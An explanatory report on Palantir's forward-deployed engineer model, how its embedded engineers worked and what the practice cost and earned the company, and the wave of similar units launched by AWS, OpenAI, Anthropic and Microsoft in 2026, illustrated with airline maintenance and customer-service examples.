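# Palantir's forward-deployed engineer model and the AWS unit built on it in 2026

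## What is a forward-deployed engineer, and what did AWS announce?

A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer who works for a technology vendor and builds working systems inside a customer's organisation, on that customer's data and computers. Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large businesses, developed the practice in the 2000s and 2010s and still tells job applicants that it "pioneered this unique position". In August 2025, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) described a hiring spree for the role among artificial intelligence (AI) start-ups. Within a year, some of the largest sellers of AI and computing had set up units for it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing over the internet, committed $1 billion to one such unit on 30 June 2026.

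The job of forward-deployed engineer exists because some software does very little when a customer first buys it. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual reasons: the customer's data sits in old systems, its workflows are specific to it, and its security rules keep outside tools from connecting. The engineer writes the code that makes the product work under these conditions.

### An example: an airline's maintenance records

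An airline that replaces a faulty part can sometimes claim the cost back under warranty, but it has to document the claim, and the documents are scattered. Alice Belcher, who heads predictive engineering at Delta Air Lines' maintenance division, says the airline has data on 1,000 aircraft and 2,200 engines "everywhere and nowhere", according to Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO* (MRO is maintenance, repair and overhaul). Her team built an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with limited human direction. The agent finds the purchase order, reads the log pages (the entries that record an aircraft's faults and repairs), arranges the results in Foundry, a Palantir data platform, and builds the warranty claim. Belcher says the work used to be 80% finding information and 20% negotiating, and she wants to reverse that ratio.

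A vendor's engineer building the same thing at another airline would get the language model, the component that reads and writes text, ready-made, but almost everything else depends on the airline. The engineer has to get permission to reach the purchasing and maintenance systems, write code that fetches records from each, and work out which purchase order belongs to which part on which aircraft. Customers tend to think their data is already joined up. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar* that the company designed its original product for organisations with such data, then discovered that everyone claims to have it and that it is in fact "a complete mess". United Airlines addressed part of this problem in 2018 by creating a "log page object" in Palantir's software, a common form of the record that its data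 scientists, analysts and technicians could all use, according to Palantir's *United Keynote*.

The records are also hard to search because mechanics hate typing, and their entries are full of misspellings, acronyms and abbreviations. Lott and Byrd (2025), in *Southwest Airlines realizes the Power of historic data and digital maintenance*, give the example of "oxygen light", which appears in Southwest's records in various spellings, so an analyst who searches for one of them finds only some of the faults. Southwest's own staff tried to build an AI system that would give each entry a standard code for the part of the aircraft concerned, but they could not make it accurate enough. The airline turned to AIXI, a specialist supplier, whose software has done the coding since 2022. Cameron Byrd, AIXI's founder, puts its accuracy at 95% or better, but this is the company's own figure. Language models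 were much weaker then, and a current one would probably recognise "oxygen light" in any of its spellings, but it would still lack information about where the airline keeps its purchase orders.

Engineers also have to decide whether an AI system is accurate enough to put into use, so they test it on a set of cases called an evaluation. For the warranty agent, the cases might be old claims whose correct contents the airline already knows. The airline's warranty staff have to help choose them, because an outside engineer cannot tell whether a plausible claim is correct.

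Aviation law adds further limits. US federal rules, published online in the eCFR, require an airline to keep records such as the airframe's total time in service and the current status of parts with a limited life. The airline must show these records to federal inspectors on request and give many of them to the buyer when it sells the aircraft, so an error that an agent wrote into them could remain after the sale. For work in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires an authorised, certificated mechanic or repairman to sign the airworthiness release, the statement that the aircraft is fit to fly. An agent may look things up and prepare a draft, but it may not sign, so the engineer has to build the system to stop and wait for someone who can.

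Much of this work is easy to put off during a pilot, a limited trial of a system before the customer relies on it. A pilot of the warranty agent could do well on a few hundred old claims that somebody had tidied by hand. Once the system is in production, meaning people use it daily on real work, the engineers have to deal with untidy records, access rights and signatures all at once. In Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026), Brian Mitchell, a director at AWS, said of customers' attempts to make AI part of a running business that "it breaks at the last mile". He blames integration, governance and operations, not the model. AWS has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells help with those things, but the airlines' experience mostly supports it.

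Packaged products need less fitting than a bare model, but they still need some. Southwest bought Agentforce, a customer-service agent from the software company Salesforce, to answer travellers' questions about matters such as baggage and refunds. This is far simpler than working with maintenance records, since the agent mostly answers from text the airline has already approved. Even so, Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026) describes how Salesforce's own FDEs worked closely with the airline's staff, testing and adjusting the agent. They had to find out how tightly to script it. It may ask a traveller to clarify a question at most twice before passing the case to a human, and it hands over anything about safety or legal matters immediately. Southwest introduced it in phases from November 2025. Salesforce reports that it now resolves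 45% of cases, over more than two million interactions.

Someone has to do the fitting, but it need not be a vendor's engineer. Delta Air Lines used its own staff to do it on a platform it had bought. Southwest used a specialist for its maintenance records and a vendor's FDEs for its customer service. In Rijo's account, the defining feature of the FDE model is that the vendor, rather than the customer or a consultancy, employs the person who writes the connecting code. Zymbly, a start-up that sells maintenance software to airlines, advertises such a job. Its engineers work in hangars, at airport gates and in control centres, and the new recruit will often be the only Zymbly employee on site.

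### How the role differs from its neighbours

Forward-deployed engineering overlaps with several older occupations, and the titles are used so loosely that a buyer can easily confuse them. The table gives the typical case for each.

| Role | Who employs the person | Writes production code? | When they arrive | What they leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-deployed engineer | The vendor | Yes, in the customer's own systems | Usually once the customer has a problem to solve with the product; sometimes earlier, to help win the sale | A working system, plus lessons for the vendor's product |
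| Product engineer | The vendor | Yes, in the product that all customers share | Seldom works at a customer's site | A feature that every customer can use |
| Solutions engineer | The vendor | Rarely | Before the sale and during set-up | A demonstration, a design or a configuration |
| Management consultant | A consulting firm | Usually not | Before the customer has decided what to do | An analysis and recommendations |
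| Systems integrator | An independent services firm, such as Accenture or Capgemini | Yes | After the customer has chosen its technology | An installed system, often with a support contract |

Product engineers and FDEs both write the vendor's code, but Palantir's staff describe a product engineer's work as "one capability, many customers" and an FDE's as "one customer, many capabilities", as Rijo quotes them. Writing code directly on the customer's infrastructure distinguishes an FDE from a solutions engineer. At OpenAI, FDEs do this, while solutions architects, whose job is similar to a solutions engineer's, rarely do.

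Systems integrators are the hardest to distinguish from FDEs because their programmers may do much the same work. They write production code to fit other companies' technology into a client's operations, but they have no direct way to change the product. If an FDE finds that three airlines all need the same tool for matching purchase orders to log pages, the vendor can build it once and ship it to all its customers. An integrator can reuse the tool only with its own clients. For Ray Wang, the chief executive of the analyst firm Constellation Research, this difference defines the role. He says a real FDE takes a customer's requirement and puts it "back into the product", and complains that the market is full of "fake FDEs" who are really sales staff under a new title.

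The complaint has some merit, and customers can learn little from the job title alone about what they will get. Orosz found that every company defined the job differently, with some leaning towards closing sales and others towards building the core product. One start-up, Lindy, expected its FDEs to act as the customer's technical consultant. Palantir expects FDEs to spend only about a quarter of their time on site, and the healthcare software company Commure expects up to half.

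### How cloud and model providers earn their money

A cloud provider such as AWS owns data centres and rents out computing power, storage and software. Its customers mostly pay for what they use. AWS's revenue was $37.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier (Quartz, 2026). A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains AI models and sells access to them through subscriptions or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. API customers usually pay for the amount of text processed. OpenAI says more than a million businesses have adopted its products and APIs.

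Both kinds of company thus depend heavily on consumption revenue, which rises with the customer's use of computing or AI models, rather than on a fixed licence fee. A warranty agent that handles a few hundred claims in a pilot and then stops earns its suppliers almost nothing, while one in production brings in revenue every working day because it keeps using a model and rented computers. The two kinds of company also buy from and sell to each other. Amazon (2026) told investors that OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips, through AWS from 2027.

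### The announcement of 30 June 2026, and the launches around it

Francessca Vasquez, AWS's vice president of frontier AI engineering and services, announced AWS Forward Deployed Engineering on 30 June 2026. Amazon committed $1 billion to the unit, whose engineers are to join customers' teams, help them get AI agents into production, and leave them able to run the resulting systems without AWS. The engineers work in pods of five or six, each placed with one customer for about 45 days at a time. Reuters, which interviewed Vasquez, described the $1 billion as an initial sum and reported that AWS planned to have "thousands" of employees in the unit, including new hires and transfers from within the company. Constellation Research reported that the unit would start with hundreds. The $1 billion covers salaries, market development funds, cash and credit investments, and allocations for partner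 firms. Early customers include the National Football League, the car-market services company Cox Automotive and Southwest Airlines, although Amazon has not described what its engineers do at Southwest.

AWS made its move in the middle of a rush. Four launches came within nine weeks:

- **4 May 2026.** Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a new services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. It will build Claude into the operations of mid-sized businesses, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026).
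- **11 May 2026.** OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment, and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 FDEs and deployment specialists.
- **30 June 2026.** AWS announced its $1 billion unit.
- **2 July 2026.** Microsoft introduced Microsoft Frontier Company, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 people. Headlines made them all engineers, but Microsoft's own phrase is "industry and engineering experts".

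Reports differ on whether AWS was early or late to adopt the model. Constantin (2026), in *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers*, called Amazon the first cloud giant to copy Palantir's practice. Bensinger thought it "a bit late to the party" and pointed out that Google Cloud and Salesforce already offered versions of the service. Google Cloud had announced a $750 million programme for its partners that included sending out its own FDEs, so Constantin's description is accurate only for a dedicated unit on this scale. By September, Fortune (2026) found Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all advertising for forward-deployed engineers.

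By 2026, Palantir had been sending engineers to its customers for well over a decade to sell its own software. AWS, by contrast, sells computing to almost anyone. What did AWS take from Palantir besides the job title? And why did companies that earn their money from computing and models want to put engineers inside their customers' organizations?

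## How did Palantir's embedded engineers work?

Palantir started in 2003 to sell data-analysis software to American intelligence agencies. A software company would usually interview some users, get a sample of their data, build a first version at its own office and correct it as complaints came in. Palantir could not do most of this with the agencies. According to *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer* (2026), they could not openly share their data or say clearly what they needed, and their ways of working kept changing. Even a demonstration could take weeks of non-disclosure agreements and security clearances, as Rijo describes. So Palantir sent engineers to work beside the analysts, where they could see the real data, watch what people did with it and change the software on the spot.

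Secrecy was only part of the difficulty, because most people struggle to describe their own work even when they are free to talk about it. Qureshi (2024), in *Reflections on Palantir*, a memoir of eight years at the company, argues that an engineer on site learns how people actually work, which the usual written list of requirements leaves out. This would explain why Palantir kept embedding engineers when it began selling to manufacturers and hospitals, which had far less to keep secret. Even so, Qureshi writes that the company "floundered for years" in its government business.

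### Where the title came from

Shyam Sankar says he coined the term "forward-deployed engineer" in 2007. According to an October 2026 article in The Register, chief executive Alex Karp credited the quality of French restaurants to waiters who are practically part of the kitchen, and asked Sankar to create something similar with engineers. Such waiters know how the cooks work, so they can suggest a dish, or a change to one, that suits the diner. The engineer would play the same role at the customer's site. Sankar wrote on his Substack, in a passage Rijo quotes, that these engineers make sure the software "solves their problem and not some proxy for their problem".

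Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives a later, more mundane origin. According to Hollands, Palantir already employed solutions engineers and integration engineers, who rank low in most engineering departments, and in 2011 it gave them a grander title. Andrusko (2026), in *The Palantirization of everything*, also for a16z, and Orosz both date the whole model to the early 2010s.

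The Register did not verify Sankar's date, which he was recalling after nearly twenty years. But Sankar was describing his own part, while Hollands gives no source for 2011. Both dates could be right if Sankar thought of the phrase in 2007 and Palantir made it an official title in 2011.

According to *Forward-Deployed Didn't Start in Tech* (2026), engineers in defence, heavy industry and government had worked this way for decades before the practice had its name. Hollands thinks the name still mattered, because it attracted capable engineers who would otherwise have looked down on customer work. Palantir still uses the hardship of the work to attract recruits. Meline von Brentano, its head of digital transformation strategy, wrote in August 2026 that the company hired the best software engineers and "ejected them from the comfort of a Palo Alto office", and that by doing so it beat much richer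 companies to the best people (quoted in Fore, *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, 2026).

### Delta, Echo and Dev

Internally, Palantir called an embedded engineer a Delta. Hollands links the name to Delta Force, the US Army's special operations unit, although Delta is also the word for D in the military spelling alphabet. Palantir called the Delta's non-engineering colleague an Echo, the word for E in the same alphabet.

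Bob McGrew, an early Palantir employee who later ran research at OpenAI, described the model to start-up founders in Y Combinator's *The FDE Playbook for AI Startups with Bob McGrew* (2025). According to Summify's summary of the talk, the Echo team's embedded analysts managed the customer relationship and identified problems worth solving, while the Delta team's highly skilled engineers built and deployed the solutions. The third group, the Devs, stayed at headquarters and built the product that all customers shared.

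Suppose the customer is a hospital that cannot find beds quickly enough. The Echo spends a few days with the nurses and discovers that they phone each ward to ask about empty beds. The Echo also has to learn which manager can release the admissions records and whether the nurses would trust a screen more than a phone call. The Delta connects the admissions records to the cleaning rota and builds the screen. A Dev, who may never see the hospital, notices that Deltas at several customers have each written code to fetch records from the same brand of database, and builds one connector for all of them.

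Deltas followed the rule "one customer, many capabilities" and Devs followed "one capability, many customers", which determined what each could ignore. The Delta at the hospital might need a connector, a map and a forecast of admissions within a month, and did not have to ask whether any other customer would want them. The Dev had to make the connector work everywhere and could ignore the habits of one hospital. Qureshi says the Delta's job was to solve the customer's problem, "and to hell with generalizability".

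Customer teams were small, often four or five people, and worked with little supervision. When Qureshi joined in 2015, Palantir expected its forward-deployed engineers to spend three or four days a week at the customer's offices. It now asks them to spend a quarter of their time there. Orosz describes engineers who alternated between working as Deltas on customer teams and doing Devs' work on core product teams.

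The Delta and Echo roles overlapped. Deltas also had to win the trust of senior people, learn the customer's vocabulary and play some office politics. An engineer who missed social cues was unlikely to get the data. Palantir sent new recruits *Impro*, a book about theatrical improvisation, which Qureshi found useful because it explains how people signal high or low status through posture and movement. Palantir's current job advertisement, which Fore quotes, compares the role to that of a start-up's chief technology officer and describes a possible day that includes coding a web application and talking to the customer's executives.

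Until 2016, according to Orosz, Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers than software engineers. This often-repeated comparison is hard to interpret because Qureshi recalls that almost everyone at the company had the title of forward-deployed engineer, apart from the chief executive and five or six directors. A count by title would include people who rarely visited a customer, though Orosz may well have counted only the Deltas. Either way, a very large part of the engineering staff worked on individual customers' problems, which is unusual for a software company.

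### From a customer's problem to a product

A Delta couldn't build anything until someone released the data, and getting it was often the slowest part of the job. In a large organisation, some group controls each important data source, and its members may owe their positions to that control. Qureshi recalls customers who bought a pilot of eight to twelve weeks. The team would spend nearly all of it negotiating for access, then scramble in the final week to build something to show. Being there in person helped. In an interview that Lenny Distilled (2025) excerpts, Qureshi says that a few days with a customer, perhaps with a dinner, build much more trust than a Zoom sales call.

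Once the team had the data, it built a rough version and showed it to the people who would use it. In the same interview, Qureshi describes holding meetings on Monday, building that night, showing the result on Tuesday, changing it that night, and continuing this way for four or five rounds a week. The speed matters because people can criticise a screen much more easily than they can specify one. A nurse, for example, can see at once what is wrong with a design even if she could never have written down the right one.

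Speed also made customers more patient. They were used to contractors who spent years installing large business systems, and they expected little. When a group of engineers in their twenties produced working software within a week or two, people noticed, and the team could ask for more data and more of the staff's time.

The product engineers then looked for parts of the result that could be used for other customers. Summify reports that McGrew described the Delta as laying a "gravel road" for one customer, which the product team uses to plan a "paved highway" for later ones. The quarrels over data access are an example. Some gatekeepers were protecting their own importance, but others were reasonably worried about who would see what. To address that worry, Palantir built controls into its software, with rules about which users may see which rows of a table, markings for sensitive material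 and a log of who did what. Later teams could offer these controls in their first meeting with a nervous data owner. Qureshi thinks that installing Palantir often left a company's data more secure than before.

Each such tool spared later Deltas some drudgery, so they could get further into the next customer's problem in the same time. Start-ups commonly do such close, unscalable work for their first customer and then stop. According to *Lessons from Bob McGrew*, McGrew sees the Palantir model as repeating that work in one part of the market after another.

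Software companies normally keep custom work to a minimum because it ties up expensive people on something only one customer will use. Summify credits Sankar in particular with seeing it as the way to find out what the product should be. This depended on the Devs at headquarters generalising what the embedded engineers built. If they had never done so, Palantir would have had many systems that each served one customer, and it would have been a consultancy with unusually good programmers, which is what many outsiders thought it was.

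### Building the A350 at Airbus

Qureshi's first real engagement was with Airbus. He moved to Toulouse for a year and worked in the factory four days a week alongside the manufacturing staff. The Airbus chief executive had told Palantir that his biggest problem was raising production of the A350, then a new long-range airliner, so the team built software to help do that.

On a final assembly line, an airliner moves from station to station as different teams fit its parts. If a part is missing, the team has to work around the gap and leave a job for a later team, which may not know it is coming. Airbus's records of these problems were split among work orders, lists of missing parts, and reports of quality problems, which manufacturers call non-conformities.

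Palantir's team put them all into one interface. Qureshi describes it as "Asana, but for building planes" (Asana is a program that office teams use to track tasks). People on the line could check off finished work, see what other teams were doing, locate parts and look at the schedule.

They could also search old quality problems, even when the wording differed. If a fitter found that a bracket did not sit flat against the frame, and another team had already reported the same fault in quite different words, the fitter would have a good chance of finding that report and seeing how the team had dealt with it.

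Qureshi says that these were basic features, and that they had a large effect because most business software is so poor. The team contributed by finding out which features mattered in this factory and getting the data to run them. A programmer in California working from a list of requirements might have built the task tracker, but the list is less likely to have mentioned the fitter's problem with wording.

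Qureshi writes that the software helped Airbus build A350s four times as fast while maintaining its quality standards. It is impossible to tell how much of that increase the software caused, because factories usually speed up on a new aircraft as workers and suppliers gain experience, Airbus was also trying to increase production in other ways, and nobody ran a second assembly line without Palantir for comparison. Qureshi also worked on the project and still held Palantir shares when he wrote about it. Airbus later built much more with Palantir, in a data platform called Skywise, which is better evidence that it found the software useful.

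### Foundry and the ontology

Palantir's original product, Gotham, served defence and intelligence customers. Sankar told Stratechery that the goal was to analyse data, but that the company first had to turn data integration into a product. Integration means getting data out of separate systems, cleaning it and putting it where people can use it. Without tools for this, each customer would have needed a consulting project lasting five years or more.

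Foundry, the platform that Palantir launched in 2016, grew largely out of such tools. Deltas at customer sites did a lot of tedious work by hand, and the product engineers automated it piece by piece. Qureshi names three of the resulting tools: Magritte, which brings in data from other companies' systems, such as the business software SAP; Contour, which lets people chart data by pointing and clicking; and Workshop, which builds simple web applications.

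Palantir made customers use its internal tools early, even when the experience was painful, according to *Nabeel Qureshi*, a summary of an interview with him. Letting customers use the tools seemed radical at the time because Palantir had made them for its own engineers and they were not ready for outsiders.

Once the data is connected, people still need to know what it refers to. A factory's databases hold tables full of codes, and the same aircraft may appear under one number in the work orders and another in the quality reports. Palantir handles this with an ontology, a model that sits on top of the databases and describes the customer's objects, the relations between them and the actions that people may take on them. The "log page object" that United Airlines created in 2018 is one such object. Simple ontologies for the factory and the hospital might contain the following.

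| | Aircraft assembly line | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Aircraft, station, work order, part, non-conformity | Patient, bed, ward, cleaning job |
| Relations | This work order needs that part; this non-conformity affects that aircraft | This patient occupies that bed; this bed belongs to that ward |
| Permitted actions | A team leader may move a work order to another station | A ward manager may reserve a bed |

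A user can then ask which aircraft are waiting for a given part without knowing which database holds the answer. Alcazar's *What Palantir actually sells* (2026) compares the effect to a live strategy game, in which every plane, patient or shipment is an object on one shared map.

The bottom row of the table shows how an ontology differs from an ordinary reporting screen. BTW Media's *Palantir's real AI test is whether the ontology still holds months later* gives the example of late shipments. A dashboard can display them, but it doesn't contain the rules for who may change a shipment's priority or whether a substitute part is approved. Somebody has to learn the customer's rules for these decisions and put them into the software.

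Palantir still needed Deltas after it built Foundry, because each customer has different objects, relations and permissions to define. Devs could build the tools for defining them once, since those tools are the same for every customer. But a Delta or an Echo still has to discover, for example, that a station on a particular assembly line may borrow parts from the next one only with a supervisor's consent.

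Foundry's ontology probably came only in part from the Airbus engagement, though the interview summary traces it there. Qureshi's own memoir lists "ontology" among Palantir's old words, so the company seems to have had the idea already and to have worked out at Airbus what it should look like for industry.

Foundry changed who did the work. It absorbed much of what the Deltas had been building separately, and Palantir brought many of them back into core engineering, as Rijo reports. Customers took over some of the remaining work. Meurer, a former Palantir employee whose talk AI Engineer (2026) summarises, says Skywise enabled thousands of Airbus engineers to do forward-deployed work on Foundry themselves. The number is her impression, and nobody seems to have measured how well those engineers did the work.

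Teaching therefore became part of the job. Palantir's engineers and deployment strategists, its newer title for people who do an Echo's kind of work, now run boot camps where customers learn to build on the software. Palantir has since added a tool called AI FDE, which uses language models for some of the same tasks. Meurer stresses that the role kept its older duties as it gained new ones.

### What it cost the people involved

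Deltas wrote code to get a job done fast. Qureshi admits that this usually meant hacky workarounds and technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone has to fix later. Often a Dev had to fix them and make the code reliable enough for every customer. The two could easily have quarreled, for example when a Delta had promised one customer a fix by Thursday to a tool that a Dev had to keep stable for everyone else. Qureshi thinks Palantir needed both kinds of engineer, and rotating people between the two roles must have helped each side understand the other's complaints.

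The field teams' freedom had drawbacks. By Qureshi's account, nobody at Palantir could tell anybody else what to do, and colleagues told admiring stories about an engineer who ignored a director and built something that became critical infrastructure. But the company also felt as if it had no clear strategy, with clever people building "little fiefdoms" and going in random directions. Under these conditions, teams must sometimes have unknowingly written the same tool twice, though Qureshi does not say how often.

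The interview summary describes one check, a standard review called the "murder board". Three or four people who knew nothing about a project would try to tear apart a two-page plan for it. This can expose a weak plan, but it is less clear that it would expose a duplicate, since the reviewers were unfamiliar with the work.

Qureshi sums up Palantir's attitude to travel as "get on a plane first, ask questions later". After a call from a colleague, an engineer would book a flight for first thing the next morning, sometimes to a very obscure place. Travel spending was out of control for a long time, and many of the engineers reached the upper tiers of United Airlines' frequent-flyer scheme. Qureshi thinks the money was well spent because of how much the company learned. Palantir paid less than the market rate and expected long hours, and it told recruits about both.

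LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) warns that the role involves heavy travel and a risk of burnout across the industry. There is little evidence on burnout at Palantir. Qureshi says people commonly stayed for five years or more, which does not suggest widespread burnout. But Qureshi stayed for eight years, and people who left after one might describe the work differently.

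## Did the model pay for Palantir?

Outsiders could only guess what the embedded engineers cost until August 2020, when Palantir published its accounts in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), which it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Palantir had lost money every year since its founding in 2003, including $580 million in 2019 on revenue of $743 million. By June 2020 its accumulated deficit, roughly the sum of its past losses, had reached $3.96 billion, slightly more than its total revenue since 2008.

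Six years later Palantir is highly profitable. It earned $1.128 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Palantir Technologies Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026). A company full of embedded engineers can evidently make money, but it is harder to tell whether the engineers are the reason. The S-1 is unusually helpful on this because it lists what Palantir spent on new customers and what they later brought in.

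### What a new customer cost

Palantir usually began with a pilot that cost the customer little or nothing. A sale often took six to nine months and sometimes more than a year, and some pilots led to no sale.

To keep track of this spending, Palantir put every customer into one of three phases on 31 December each year. Customers in the Acquire phase had brought in less than $100,000 that year, typically because they were still in a pilot. Customers that had brought in more than $100,000 were in the Expand phase if they still cost Palantir more than they paid, and in the Scale phase if they covered their costs. A customer could move in either direction or skip Expand.

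Palantir used contribution margin to decide whether a customer covered its costs. It defines this as revenue minus cost of revenue and sales and marketing expenses, divided by revenue, excluding stock-based pay. Cost of revenue is mainly the pay of the people who run and support the software for paying customers, plus rented computing. Sales and marketing includes the people who carry out pilots. Palantir divided both expenses among its customers largely by staff time, so the cost of six engineers at one factory was charged to that factory's account. In 2019, the whole company had revenue of $742.6 million. Subtracting $214.5 million in cost of revenue and $370.9 million in sales and marketing expenses left $157.2 million, a contribution margin of 21%.

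Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2020, its first annual report as a listed company, lets readers follow its 2019 customers into 2020. Each group in the table contains the same customers in both years. Palantir gave the Expand and Scale results as percentages, so the dollar amounts for those two groups are approximate.

| Phase at the end of 2019 | Revenue, 2019 | Contribution, 2019 | Revenue, 2020 | Contribution, 2020 |
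|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | $0.6m | −$65.4m | $77.1m | $13.2m |
| Expand | $176.3m | −$76m (−43%) | $360.4m | $169m (47%) |
| Scale | $565.7m | $311m (55%) | $613.4m | $429m (70%) |

Palantir lost about $76 million on the Expand customers in 2019. In 2020 the same customers paid twice as much, took less staff time per dollar they paid, and contributed $169 million, more than double the earlier loss. Palantir spent $66 million on the Acquire customers in 2019 for almost no revenue and lost another $13.9 million on them in the first half of 2020. They contributed $27 million in the second half, which left Palantir with about $52 million still to recover at the end of the year. At that rate, it could recover the rest in roughly another year.

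Following a fixed group of customers gives much better evidence than comparing the three phases within a single year, which would show very little because Scale customers are profitable by definition. The fixed group still includes customers that gave up after a pilot, so the costs of failure count too. However, some improvement was likely anyway, because Palantir had selected the Expand customers for having just had a loss-making year with them. Two years is also a short part of these relationships. Palantir's twenty largest customers in 2019 had been with it for 6.6 years on average, and the S-1 does not give its early losses on them.

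### A consultancy valued as a software company?

A consultancy sells its staff's time, so it has to hire more people to earn more. A software company writes a product once and sells it many times, and investors pay far more for each dollar of its revenue. Sceptics suspected Palantir was a consultancy valued like a software company. The Generalist's *Palantir in 1 minute*, written when Palantir listed, called it "part software firm, part consultancy".

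Palantir listed a version of this worry among its risks, warning investors that customers might not accept a "product-based business model, instead of a labor-based business model". Peng (2020) remarked in *Palantir Shows Its Cards* that the company had summarised the question he had asked about it four years earlier.

Palantir's gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, was 67% in 2019, which looks much more like software than consulting. But gross margin doesn't account for the cost of engineers who worked on pilots, because Palantir counted it under sales and marketing, which came to 61% of revenue. Cost of revenue and sales and marketing together show that Palantir spent about $93 of every $100 it earned on winning customers and installing and supporting their systems. That left $7 for developing the product and running the company, which together cost $84. Some of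 the $93 went on ordinary salespeople, marketing and computing, and Palantir did not publish the embedded engineers' share, but the sceptics still had a good case in 2019.

Euromoney's *Corporate finance* ridiculed contribution margin as a way of ignoring a company's other running costs. The complaint is fair if someone uses the figure to measure profit. In 2019 Palantir had a contribution margin of 21% but an operating margin (what remains of revenue after all running costs) of −78%. For assessing the charge that Palantir is a consultancy, though, contribution margin is more useful than gross margin because it includes the labour cost of the pilots.

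The main weakness of contribution margin here is that it excludes pay in shares. Palantir paid salaries below the market rate, as Qureshi recalls, and also gave its staff shares, so the shares were part of what an embedded engineer cost. Including them as a cost lowers the 2019 contribution margin from 21% to 7%. The different margins are also easy to confuse. The Generalist reported "gross margins of 55% at scale", but 55% was the contribution margin of the Scale customers.

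Palantir also depended on very few customers. The twenty largest brought in 67% of its revenue in 2019, an average of $24.8 million each, and the top three brought in 28%. One would expect this, since only a very large contract could pay for the teams of expensive engineers Palantir put in each customer's offices. But it was risky, because many contracts let the customer leave with three to six months' notice, and Palantir acknowledged that some important customers had already cut their spending or left.

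### How Palantir came to need fewer engineers

At the end of 2019 Palantir had 2,391 full-time employees and about $311,000 of revenue per employee. To rebut the accusation that it was a consultancy, it had to raise that figure by earning the same revenue with less work in the field. Foundry helped by turning tools that forward-deployed engineers had built by hand into standard parts. The S-1 describes two further changes.

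Palantir's software runs in commercial clouds, in customers' own data centres and on classified networks with no connection to the internet, and every copy needs frequent updates. Installing these separately at each site would mean more work with every new customer, so Palantir built Apollo, a system that delivers them all from one place. Between the second quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, the number of upgrades its engineers could handle rose from 20,000 a week to more than 41,000.

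The other was faster installation. Over the same year Palantir cut the average time to install its software and begin work with a customer to 14 days, less than a fifth of what it had been. It also built ready-made connections to the business systems in which large companies keep their accounts and orders. Palantir says customers could start building applications on that data in "as few as 4 days", down from "as many as 45 days". The comparison is flattering because it sets the best case of one year against the worst case of another. Installation is also only the first part of a Delta's work.

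The accounts for the first half of 2020 suggest that the gain was real. Revenue was 49% higher than a year earlier, while the costs that count towards contribution margin fell from $269 million to $250 million. Palantir's staff had largely stopped travelling because of the pandemic, which saved about $20 million and explains the whole fall in those costs. Excluding travel, Palantir therefore supported about 50% more revenue at roughly the same cost.

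Contribution margin excludes the cost of product development, so a company can also improve it by moving engineers from customers' sites into that work. Palantir rotated its engineers between the two. But its research and development spending fell slightly in those six months, and it assigned fewer staff to that work, so rotation can't explain the improvement.

In 2023 Palantir launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data and operations, and began running short "bootcamps" to sell it. According to Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, a bootcamp produces a working process on the customer's actual data within days. Palantir still generally pays for bootcamps and pilots itself, with no guarantee of a sale, but it loses far less when a prospect walks away after a few days than after a pilot of eight to twelve weeks, the length Qureshi remembers.

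Some customers now pay for the trial as well. In 6ix's transcript, *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief revenue officer Ryan Taylor described a clothing company that attended an "agent camp" in the second quarter of 2026 and then signed up for a $2.5 million pilot. By the end of September it had agreed to a contract worth $11.5 million a year. An industrial materials company went from a pilot of nearly $3 million to a contract worth $29 million a year over the same two quarters. Taylor chose successes and gave no figure for how many pilots fail.

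The effect on the accounts has been large:

| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.74bn | $2.87bn | $4.48bn |
| Gross margin | 67% | 80% | 82% |
| Sales and marketing, as a share of revenue | 61% | 31% | 23% |
| Contribution margin | 21% | 60% | 66% |
| Operating margin | −78% | 11% | 32% |
| Top twenty customers' share of revenue | 67% | 45% | 42% |

Contribution margin rose by 45 percentage points in six years, while gross margin rose by only 15. Most of the improvement therefore came from spending a smaller share of revenue on sales and marketing, where Palantir counts the cost of pilots. With share pay included in costs, Palantir went from keeping $7 of every $100 of revenue in 2019 to keeping $59 in 2025, which a consultancy could hardly do.

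Palantir's workforce has grown much more slowly than its revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue rose by 63% while headcount barely grew and the sales force shrank, according to Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Management partly credited Palantir's own AI tools. For 2025, the increases in payroll costs that Palantir reported add up to about $142 million, while revenue rose by $1.6 billion.

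Some of the growth in field work may have gone to people not included in Palantir's headcount. Its spending on subcontractors and field-service representatives rose by $67 million in 2025, more than twice the rise in payroll for its own staff who run and support customers' systems. Together, the two increases still come to only about 13 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

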